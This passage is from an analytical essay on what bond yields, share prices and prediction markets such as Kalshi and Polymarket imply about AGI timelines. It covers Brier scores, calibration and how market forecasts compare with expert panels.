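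Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote *AGI and the EMH*. They concluded that either markets combine information well and transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets badly underestimate how soon it will arrive. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), adds evidence that countries with higher expected and actual growth tend to have higher real rates. Earlier research, which often used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

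Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "growth" covers different things. People have less reason to save if AI mostly gives them more of what they already buy, but if it brings things nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds 20 years to their lives, they might save more to afford them.

People who fear extinction may still save, since many would keep a pension in case they are wrong. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In its model, households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more of the work it does. Competition for wealth raises one-year rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without that competition.

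A more basic objection is that few investors may have thought about transformative AI at all. Bond yields depend on pension funds, banks and ordinary savers as well as on people in San Francisco. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and Roytburg reports that most respondents expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. If bond investors think the same, low rates reflect their expectations, which may be wrong.

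Investors who know the interest rate is wrong could in principle correct it by trading. If the yield on a 30-year real bond that makes a single payment at maturity rose from 2 to 10 per cent, its price would fall by about 90 per cent, so investors who had bet against such bonds would make a large profit. But they would have to pay to keep that bet open, possibly for many years. If the rest of the market changes its view only when AGI arrives, they will collect their profit when they are already rich or about to die, and the money is less useful to them. The bond market is far deeper than Polymarket, but the long wait and the reduced value of the winnings discourage traders there too.

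Roytburg reports that real rates have climbed three to four percentage points since 2021. Ten-year real yields were around −1 per cent for much of that year, so this would put them at roughly 2 to 3 per cent in September 2026. Much of the rise came in 2022, before ChatGPT launched, when the US Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Halperin attributes part of the overall rise to the big technology companies' spending on AI, now about 2 per cent of GDP a year. That spending raises demand for loans whether or not it leads to AGI.

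Investment suggests more optimism than bond yields do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that technology companies' spending, together with industry forecasts, implies expectations of high growth, though with great uncertainty. The companies may be more hopeful than the people who buy government bonds.

### Bond yields around model releases

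The level of interest rates has too many causes to reveal much about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed around news. They measured the change in US government bond yields from six weeks before to six weeks after each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

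At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points. The fall usually began in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers sometimes had early access. An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek, and found an average fall of more than 0.12 percentage points.

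Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how easily chance could produce such a result. In one test, they replaced the release dates 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In another, they kept the dates but shifted the yields backwards and forwards in time, which meant dropping releases after early July 2025.

They also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus median for the first general AI system, the question with the model car, moved earlier or later around the release date. They counted an earlier median as good news about AI progress. The table shows how often changes at least as extreme as those observed would appear if releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

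| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Good news (17) | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Good news (17) | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news (13) | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| Bad news (13) | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for good news over the shorter period and weak for all releases over the longer one. Dropping any one, two or three dates did not reverse the good-news result, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The result also remained after controlling for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news.

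The argument about saving predicts nearly the opposite, that yields should rise if good news about AI makes people expect explosive growth or extinction. In a simple model, the average fall in yields would mean that each release lowered expected yearly growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome here is either extinction or an end to scarcity, which the earlier version called "doom" and "bliss". It showed that bond prices can't be used to tell the two apart, because money stops mattering in both.

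However, changing odds of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation. Either outcome would make both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds irrelevant, so a change in the odds should not affect the relative price of two such bonds with the same maturity date. That relative price did change, especially for long maturities, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

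Yields fell mostly around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner. This is hard to reconcile with Halperin's comment to Roytburg that the falling yields suggest the market "on average has been disappointed" by new models. If investors had been disappointed, yields should have fallen most when forecasters came to expect AGI later.

Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations that don't require investors to expect less growth:

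- AI may enrich shareholders while the households that buy safe bonds expect to lose out.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save a lot, which raises demand for bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

Their data don't show which of these explanations is right. The effect also seems a little too large. If 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, they would have taken 3 points off long-term rates in three years. Long-term yields were, if anything, higher at the end of 2025 than in late 2022, so other forces would have had to push them up by at least as much. More likely, part of each fall was temporary or had little to do with AI. Andrews and Farboodi followed yields for only six weeks after each release.

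Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models and found that long-term yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. He suggests that investors may expect the two kinds of AI to affect the economy differently, and that the combined effect of all releases may be smaller than the closed ones alone imply. Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, but a few open releases would not change an average dominated by closed ones.

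The bond manager PIMCO also finds that long-term yields have tended to fall around major AI news, and sees no consistent evidence of a rise. The studies mostly agree that yields fall but disagree about why, and nobody can convert a change in yields into a date for AGI without knowing what caused it.

### Share prices after the claims of September 2026

When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang welcomed AGI in September 2026, real interest rates barely moved and Nvidia's shares fell slightly. Investors may have disbelieved them, already expected a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, or believed the claim but thought AGI of this kind would not change the economy much.

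A fall in Nvidia's shares would not be evidence against AGI, because AGI could raise interest rates as well as the company's growth. A simple formula values a share at next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors require and the payout's growth rate. With a payout of $1, a required return of 7 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, the share is worth 1 / 0.04, or $25. If AGI doubled growth to 6 per cent but higher interest rates raised the required return to 12 per cent, the share would be worth 1 / 0.06, or $16.67, a third less.

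Halperin gives Roytburg further reasons to distrust share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, and competition between them could leave the industry with thin profits, as it did for Uber and Lyft. Fear of AI could also lead investors to sell shares and buy government bonds. The analyst Gil Luria offers a more ordinary explanation for Nvidia's share price, which is that traders sell the stock to raise cash for smaller AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in Nvidia's shares or the wider US market around the 30 releases they studied, whether the news was good or bad.

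The small response of interest rates is also weak evidence. Andrews and Farboodi needed dozens of releases to detect an average change of about a tenth of a percentage point over several weeks. A change of that size after a single release would be indistinguishable from ordinary movements.

### Comparing bond yields with AGI contracts

On AI, bond yields are a much better guide to whether investors think a transformation is likely than to the exact odds. Suppose real rates would normally stay at 2 per cent for 30 years, but would jump to 10 per cent after five years if AI brought explosive growth. A 30-year real bond that makes a single payment is then worth the average of its values with and without the jump, weighted by probability:

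| Probability of explosive growth in five years | Yield on the 30-year real bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 14% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 71% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 8.6% |

A 14 per cent chance adds only 0.4 points to the yield, which a change in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide. Real yields of 2 to 3 per cent are therefore compatible with a price of either 14 cents or 2 cents on an AGI contract.

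In June 2026, Kalshi's contracts implied a 71 per cent chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030. If bond investors thought explosive growth was equally likely to start by about 2031, the 30-year real yield should be above 5 per cent. Holding yields two points or more below the level most investors thought was right would take an enormous amount of money, whereas a few hundred dollars can move an AGI contract.

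Bond investors could still be wrong about AI, but the two markets' prices can be consistent. Traders can expect a company to claim AGI within a few years without expecting the economy to grow at 10 per cent. The comparison is also less useful if AGI changes the economy more slowly. If real rates rose only to 5 per cent after AGI, a 71 per cent chance would give a yield of about 3.6 per cent. That is close enough to recent yields that ordinary influences on interest rates could explain the gap.

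## How accurate these forecasts have been

After the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Kalshi announced that its markets had picked the winner in 98 per cent of races. The share of correct picks is a poor measure of how good the probabilities were. Better measures exist, but mostly for elections and sport, and only a handful of AI contracts have settled.

### Correct picks, calibration and the Brier score

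Suppose three forecasters pick the same favourites in ten races, and seven of the favourites win.

| Forecaster | Probability given to the favourites | Correct picks | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% in all ten races | 7 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 95% in all ten races | 7 | No | 0.27 |
| Cara | 80% in five races (four won), 60% in five (three won) | 7 | Yes | 0.20 |

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Ann's forecasts implied that her favourites would win 70 per cent of the time, and they did. Ben's forecasts implied 95 per cent, but his favourites won much less often, so he was badly overconfident.

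The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared error. With a win as 1 and a loss as 0, Ann was off by 0.3 in seven races and by 0.7 in three, so her score is

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21.

Ann, Ben and Cara made the same number of correct picks, but their scores differ. Ben did worse than somebody who knows nothing and says 50 per cent every time, which scores 0.25. Cara did better than Ann because she could tell the safer races from the riskier ones, a skill that calibration alone does not measure.

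### Kalshi's 98 per cent

HeadTopics' *Kalshi Prediction Markets Dominate 2026 Election Forecasting Accuracy* reports that the market favourite won or was leading in 479 of 487 races, the count behind Kalshi's claim of 98% accuracy. Kalshi identified the favourite in each market at 5 pm Eastern Time on election day, shortly before the first polls closed, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*, which relays reporting by The Hill.

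This tally counts a favourite at 51 cents the same as one at 99 cents. If the average favourite cost 98 cents, 98 per cent of favourites should win in a calibrated market. If the average was 92 cents, only about 448 should have won, and 479 winners would suggest that the favourites were priced too low.

*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports that on the afternoon of the election, both Kalshi and Polymarket gave Darline Graham, the Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, about a 70 per cent chance of winning. She lost, which counts as a miss, but if a market is well calibrated, its 70 per cent favourites should lose three in ten races. Kalshi would have made more correct calls if all of its 70 per cent favourites had won, but it would have been less well calibrated.

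Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told The Hill that many of the 487 races were fairly predictable before voting began, and that the early figures left out undecided races, which may be harder. If 450 of the races were never in doubt, Kalshi got 29 of the other 37 right, or 78 per cent. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) reports that three months before the vote, Kalshi's favourites were wrong in 25 House races. If Kalshi had a market on all 435 seats, its favourites were already right in 94 per cent of them.

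The figure also depends on the date of the count. Kalshi's share for the House was 95 per cent in The Hill's report, 99 per cent in HeadTopics' version and 96.6 per cent in WGCU's report a week later.

### Exchanges against poll-based models

Scoring two forecasters on the same races on the same days is more informative. Crane and Strumpf (2026, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*) did this for the last month of the 2024 campaign, using data that Kalshi supplied. They calculated a Brier score for each contest on each day, then averaged the scores.

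| 2024 contests | Money on Kalshi | Kalshi | Polymarket | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 56 state and district presidential contests | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| 19 Senate races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.229 (16 districts) | 0.192 | No forecast |

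The exchanges scored better than the models everywhere except in the House. The national row is the weakest evidence, even though it looks the most impressive, because it covers a single event. Kalshi's average probability for Trump was about 57 per cent, and the models' was about 50. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have left Kalshi with a worse score than the models, about 0.33 against 0.25. The seven battleground states aren't seven separate tests either, because they all went to Trump.

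The gap nearly disappears in the Senate races, which are a better test. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what a trader would have earned by using a model's forecasts to bet against Kalshi's prices. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the national race but gained 5 cents per dollar, before fees, on the Senate races.

In the House districts, the same trader would have made 58 cents per dollar. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 per cent every time, and it beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. These contracts had been open for six days and averaged less than $10,000 in trading each. Crane and Strumpf think low stakes were the cause, but they concede that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from a bad week. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement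 of AGI had $78,000 traded by June 2026, more than the average House contract but less than the average Senate contract, which had about $530,000.

*Price as Focal Point* cites a study by the political scientists Clinton and Huang, who seem to have found the opposite for the same elections. They put accuracy at 67 per cent for Polymarket, 78 per cent for Kalshi and 93 per cent for PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract.

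The two results can both be right, because Clinton and Huang's percentages are the shares of markets that favoured the actual outcome, and each platform listed different markets. Suppose two exchanges always have identical prices, but one lists 80 safe races and 20 toss-ups while the other lists 40 safe races and 60 toss-ups. If every safe favourite wins and half the toss-up favourites do, the favourite wins in 90 per cent of the first exchange's markets and 70 per cent of the second's.

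Crane and Strumpf avoid this by comparing prices on the same contests. PredictIt's national Brier score was 0.219, worse than Kalshi's 0.185, and it also did slightly worse in the two battleground states and two Senate races it listed. PredictIt's average probability for Trump was 53 per cent and Polymarket's was 59.5. Both count as correct picks, but Polymarket gets a better Brier score because it gave the winner a higher probability.

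The exchanges did less well in the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a New York Times analysis that found that, for most of the campaign, they were no more accurate than election forecasts based on polls and other indicators. The markets became more accurate than those forecasts only near election day, when the polls were out of date.

McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, compared Polymarket's prices on the day before the vote with forecasts from the statistician Nate Silver's model. Over 415 House districts, Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285. McClure estimated the standard error of the difference by resampling the districts 100,000 times, and the difference was about 1.5 standard errors. The two scores were almost identical in 289 districts, so nearly all of the difference comes from the other 126.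 The resampling treats districts as independent, but a national swing moves many of them together, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Polymarket did worse in the Senate races, according to a rival. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the company's own forecasters a score of 0.086 over 16 races and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Those figures assume that the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. If she lost, Polymarket's score would rise to 0.130, a change about twice as large as the gap between the two forecasters.

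### How calibration changes with subject, distance and trade size

Le compares Kalshi prices across six subjects, not just elections, using the slope *b*, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50 per cent. The typical error in the table is the average gap between the price and how often events at that price happened.

| Subject | *b*, 24–48 hours before | *b*, over a month before | Typical error | Brier score |
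|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 11.7 points | 0.119 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 2.2 points | 0.160 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.6 points | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.6 points | 0.172 |
| Sport | 1.08 | 1.74 | 0.8 points | 0.185 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.36 | 0.7 points | 0.174 |

Politics has the best Brier score but by far the worst calibration. Political prices separated winners from losers very well, but they were too close to 50 cents. Contracts at 75 cents paid out about 89 per cent of the time. Weather prices were too extreme in a contract's last two days, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts. Contracts at 75 cents then paid out about 69 per cent of the time.

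Accuracy varied with trade size mainly in politics. On Kalshi, *b* was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for those of more than 100 contracts. The larger trades were made at less accurate prices, so a large stake doesn't necessarily mean good information. On Polymarket the gap was smaller and could be due to chance. In the other five subjects, accuracy hardly varied with size.

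The direction of the error varies even within politics. The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability examined Kalshi's odds from the day before each of 645 primary elections in 2026. In the contests it classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30 per cent more often than the odds implied, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026). That would mean an underdog at 20 cents won about 26 per cent of the time, whereas Le's slope implies well under 20. The group is an advocacy organisation and chose which races counted as competitive, but primaries may really differ from general elections.

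None of these results measure AI markets separately. On Polymarket, Le puts technology launches into an "Other" group that makes up 42.5 per cent of markets and gets no slope of its own. Using a slope from another subject is not a safe substitute, because Le's attempts to predict one subject's slopes from the rest gave poor results. The study also drops trades below 5 cents or above 95, so it would exclude many AGI contracts with short deadlines.

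The finding most likely to carry over is the effect of time to settlement. More than a month out, *b* is above 1 in every subject except entertainment. Page and Clemen had already reported in 2013 that long shots are more overpriced, and favourites more underpriced, when settlement is further away. The cost of tying up money would produce the same pattern, so the finding has both a mechanism and evidence from two periods.

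One counterexample, cited in *Price as Focal Point*, is a long-run study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The exchange's prices beat polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election. But a poll measures how people would vote now, so a market can beat it that far ahead and still be biased. A hundred days is also short compared with a contract that runs to 2031.

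### AI questions that have settled

Old AI contracts are easy to find, but prices from well before they settled are not. The contracts in the table come from Polymarket.

| Contract | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2025 | 0.1 cents in the last trades | No | 0.000001 |
| Nothing Ever Happens: AI Edition, 2025 | 99.9 cents in the last trades | Almost certainly Yes | 0.000001 |
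| GPT-6 public by 30 September 2026 | About 55 cents in June 2026 | Very probably Yes | 0.20 |
| Anthropic has the best model at the end of June 2026 | 85 cents in mid-June 2026 | Not known | 0.02 if Yes, 0.72 if No |

The small errors in the top two rows are not evidence of forecasting accuracy, because everyone already knew the answer when those prices were recorded. Struct shows $358,000 of trading in the 2025 AGI contract, more than four times the amount traded in its successor by June 2026. A price from the spring or summer of 2025 would be worth scoring, but none has been found.

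"Nothing Ever Happens" was a bet against five events between 19 September and 31 December 2025, and any one of them would have settled it as No. Struct lists them:

- *Time* magazine names AI its Person of 2025.
- GPT-5 scores above 40 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.
- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A model scores at least 90 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark.
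- An AI scores at least 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

The olympiad takes place in July, so one of the five events had practically no chance of happening in the window. If the other four each had an independent 5 per cent chance, No would have had a 19 per cent chance. Traders who bought Yes early could therefore have made a decent profit just by expecting none of the events to happen that autumn.

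The GPT-6 contract is the most useful of the four because the June price came months before the deadline. Struct shows trades between 51 and 61 cents within half a day, with only $10,000 traded in total. The rule required a clearly announced public release, so a closed test would not count. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. That should have met the rule, though no record of the settlement has surfaced. If the contract settled as yes, a price of 55 cents gives a Brier score of 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast. This is only one contract, and traders had little information in June.

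Monthly contracts on the best AI model settle often enough to build a track record, but a Brier score averaged over every outcome can overstate their accuracy. January 2026's market had 25 outcomes. Suppose the favourite stood at 60 cents and lost to a rival at 40, with the other 23 companies at zero. The two leading contracts would each have a squared error of 0.36, but the average over all 25 would be only 0.03. The platform could report an excellent score for a month when its favourite lost, because it had correctly given no chance to companies like Meituan.

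We found no up-to-date score covering all of Metaculus's AI questions, so its accuracy has to be judged from individual questions. Forecasters favored the correct answer on whether an open model would match GPT-4, but two of their median dates for the first weakly general AI system have already passed. Even with good forecasts, the event should come after the median date half the time. Both dates also come from the same question, so they are weaker evidence of inaccuracy than two independent errors would be.

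A Metaculus employee compared the site with Manifold on 64 questions that a bot had copied from one to the other. Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 questions. Metaculus also had many more forecasters, so its lead may be due more to crowd size than to any effect of trading. Many of the questions concerned the war in Ukraine, and the bot's operator had picked them by personal preference, so the comparison is weak evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts.

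The settled AI questions weakly suggest that any systematic error lies in expecting dramatic milestones such as AGI too soon, and that people are less prone to this with ordinary product releases. Le's results on distant long shots are consistent with this for dramatic milestones. But the pattern is based on only a few questions, and the first contracts on dramatic milestones to settle tend to settle as No even when their prices are right.

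### Why nobody can score the long-dated prices yet

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 was priced at 44 cents in April 2026. Unless OpenAI makes that announcement sooner, there will be no outcome to compare with that price until the end of 2029.

The contracts with earlier deadlines will settle sooner, but all will settle as No until the year of the announcement. Kalshi's April prices implied a yearly chance of about 13 per cent from 2027 onwards. If that rate is correct, the chance of three years in a row without an announcement is 0.87³, or 66 per cent, and the chance falls below 5 per cent only after 22 such years. A few years without an announcement would therefore be weak evidence that the prices were too high.

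An early Yes would also prove little about the market's accuracy. If OpenAI announced AGI in 2027, the April price of 26 cents for an announcement before 2028 would have a squared error of 0.55. That is a very poor score for one forecast, but if prices are accurate, about a quarter of events priced at 26 cents should happen.

Adding contracts with different deadlines reveals little more about accuracy, because they all depend on the date AGI arrives. To tell whether events priced at 14 cents happen 14 per cent of the time or only 7 per cent, a researcher would need about 100 independent contracts at that price. With 100, the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100), or 3.5 percentage points, which is half the gap between the two rates. There are far fewer than 100 independent questions about the arrival of AGI, and there may never be that many.

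### A test that needs no outcome

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin found a way to check a series of probabilities before anyone knows the answer. A rational forecaster cannot expect her forecast to rise tomorrow, because if she did she would raise it today. Her average forecast for tomorrow must therefore equal today's. It follows that two quantities should match on average:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast.
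- **The fall in uncertainty** is the drop in *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50 per cent and zero when the answer is certain.

To see why, let *p* be today's forecast and *q* tomorrow's, where *q* equals *p* on average. The average movement, (*q* − *p*)², then equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The average fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *q* − *q*², which simplifies to the same amount.

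For example, suppose a forecast of 20 per cent has a one-in-four chance of rising to 50 per cent and a three-in-four chance of falling to 10 per cent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 20 per cent.

| News | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Movement minus fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rises to 50% | 25% | 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.18 |
| Forecast falls to 10% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
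| Average | | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

If a large set of forecasts moves more than its uncertainty falls, people are overreacting or the price contains noise. If it moves less, people are reacting too slowly.

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 reportedly went from 15 to 30 per cent after Jensen Huang's remark in March 2026, and was at about 13 in June. The movement is

0.15² + 0.17² = 0.051,

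and the fall in uncertainty is

0.15 × 0.85 − 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.014.

The price moved more than three times as much as the test allows on average. That fits the view that traders overreacted.

But the rule holds only on average, and single paths often break it. The forecaster in the example is perfectly rational, yet one time in four her movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.18. The Polymarket path exceeds it by 0.037. If other contracts varied as much as the example, a researcher would need about 32 independent contracts with an average excess of 0.037 before chance became an unlikely explanation. People also noticed the Polymarket path because of its spike, so it is not a random pick.

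The result also depends on which prices are used. Adding the 14 cents recorded on 18 May lowers the movement slightly, to 0.048, while using daily prices could raise it a great deal. If the last trade alternates between 12 and 14 cents for 100 days because some people buy and others sell, it adds 100 × 0.02², or 0.04, without anyone changing their mind. Using midpoints between the bid and ask prices would remove much of that, but a thin order book could still explain the jump to 30 per cent, in which case the excess movement would reflect a noisy price rather than irrational traders.

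Somebody with daily midpoints for several dozen unrelated AI contracts could run the test properly without waiting for AGI. The test would still miss errors in prices that don't move. A price that stays at 14 cents for months has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so it passes the test until the contract settles, however wrong it is.

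## Whether the prices are independent of expert opinion

Nobody can yet check long-dated AGI prices against outcomes, so people who quote them often argue instead that they are useful because they come from outside the field. On this argument, a forecast is stronger when traders with money at stake agree with the experts. Their agreement strengthens the forecast only if the prices are independent of expert opinion in the right sense.

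### Three senses of independence

"Independent" could mean any of these:

- The traders are not the experts.
- The traders use information that the experts don't.
- The traders' errors are uncorrelated with the experts' errors, so learning that the experts were too early would not help anyone guess whether the traders were too early as well.

A market price is a second opinion only if its errors are uncorrelated with the experts' errors. Two doctors who rely on the same contaminated blood sample will make the same mistake. Using different information usually makes errors less alike, but not always. For example, one forecaster might study chips and another software, and both might wrongly assume that progress will continue at its current pace.

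Suppose the experts' date for some milestone is typically 8 years out, in either direction, and the market's date is typically *m* years out. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the average of the two dates is typically out by

½ × √(8² + *m*² + 2 × *ρ* × 8 × *m*) years.

| Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | Market as accurate as the experts (*m* = 8) | Market less accurate (*m* = 12) |
|---|---|---|
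| 0 | 5.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | 6.9 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.9 | 7.8 years | 9.8 years |

Averaging the market's forecast with the experts' removes almost a third of the error if the two are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, but hardly any if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. If the market is also less accurate than the experts, a reader would do better to use the experts' forecast alone, which is off by only 8 years.

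Measuring the correlation for AGI dates would take many outcomes, and there are none. The available evidence is indirect and comes from the two groups' forecasts, their record on smaller questions, and what they read.

### Expert forecasts beside market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it describes as having over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI dates.

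| Source | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | June 2026 | A company announces AGI | 71% before 2030 |
| Metaculus, general system | October 2026 | One system passes four tests, including the model car | Median of November 2030 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
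| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI co-founder | Late 2025 | An AI learns new knowledge as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind co-founder | October 2023 | An AI can do the mental tasks people typically can | 50% by 2028 |

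Different definitions of AGI probably explain much of the gap between Kalshi and the panel. Under the panel's definition, AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could announce AGI long before a system met that definition. Wording matters even within one study. In the AI Impacts survey, the date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task.

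The panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the probability of AGI is 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Without it, the probability by 2039 falls to 20 per cent (0.8 × 25). The overall probability reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8), so the unconditional median is around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

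The experts are also forecasting what other panellists will say, much as traders forecast how a platform will settle a contract. Questions of this kind are hard to report correctly. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after a critic found an error in how it had framed such a question.

Some forecasters avoid the word "AGI". The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's forecasts had moved slightly earlier, but its milestone could arrive years before AGI as the panel defines it.

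Experts disagree by decades, so there is no single expert opinion for a price to be independent of. The Metaculus date is close to Legg's and far from the panel's. Metaculus forecasters may just agree with people who run laboratories, though a reader who knows only the panel might take their date for a bold outside view. The Institute's survey found industry leaders far more optimistic than its experts or the public.

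### How the panels have done so far

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had already found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in earlier forecasts on three other benchmarks.

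A reader pointed out in the comments that the hard section had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added only two to the total. So the experts were off by about three problems. If GPT-5.2's true success rate were 14 per cent, it would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question is also scored on whichever model does best, which leaves more room for luck. One result like this is fairly weak evidence against the experts.

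Their forecasts of METR's time horizon strengthen the case. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. About 84 per cent of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

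The same experts gave an even chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings, and a single model had just doubled the horizon. The experts' forecast looks too slow, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 may also be too late.

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is some evidence that their date of around 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much. A model can improve quickly on tests and still be far from outperforming good professionals in every office job. The shared mistake also suggests that the two groups tend to err in the same direction. If so, their agreement on a date is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated groups would be.

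Metaculus forecasters have made the opposite error on at least one question, since two of their median dates for a weakly general AI have passed. Averaging would help most if experts and forecasters erred in opposite directions on the same question, but these errors come from different questions. Benchmark scores can rise faster than experts expect while a milestone that includes an old Atari game arrives later than Metaculus forecasters expect. A proper test would need experts and traders to forecast the same AI questions at the same time, and no such comparison has surfaced.

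### What traders can add

Contracts on company earnings come closest to a direct test. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay if a company's earnings exceed the analysts' consensus, so traders are betting on whether the experts are wrong. One of the researchers writes in City AM (*How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*) that, a day before the results, the markets were right 78 per cent of the time and the analysts 62 per cent.

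The 78 per cent may overstate the traders' skill, because large companies beat the consensus far more often than they miss it, so someone who always bet on a beat would also have done well. Earnings also come out every quarter, so traders can learn from thousands of past results, but they have no comparable record for AGI.

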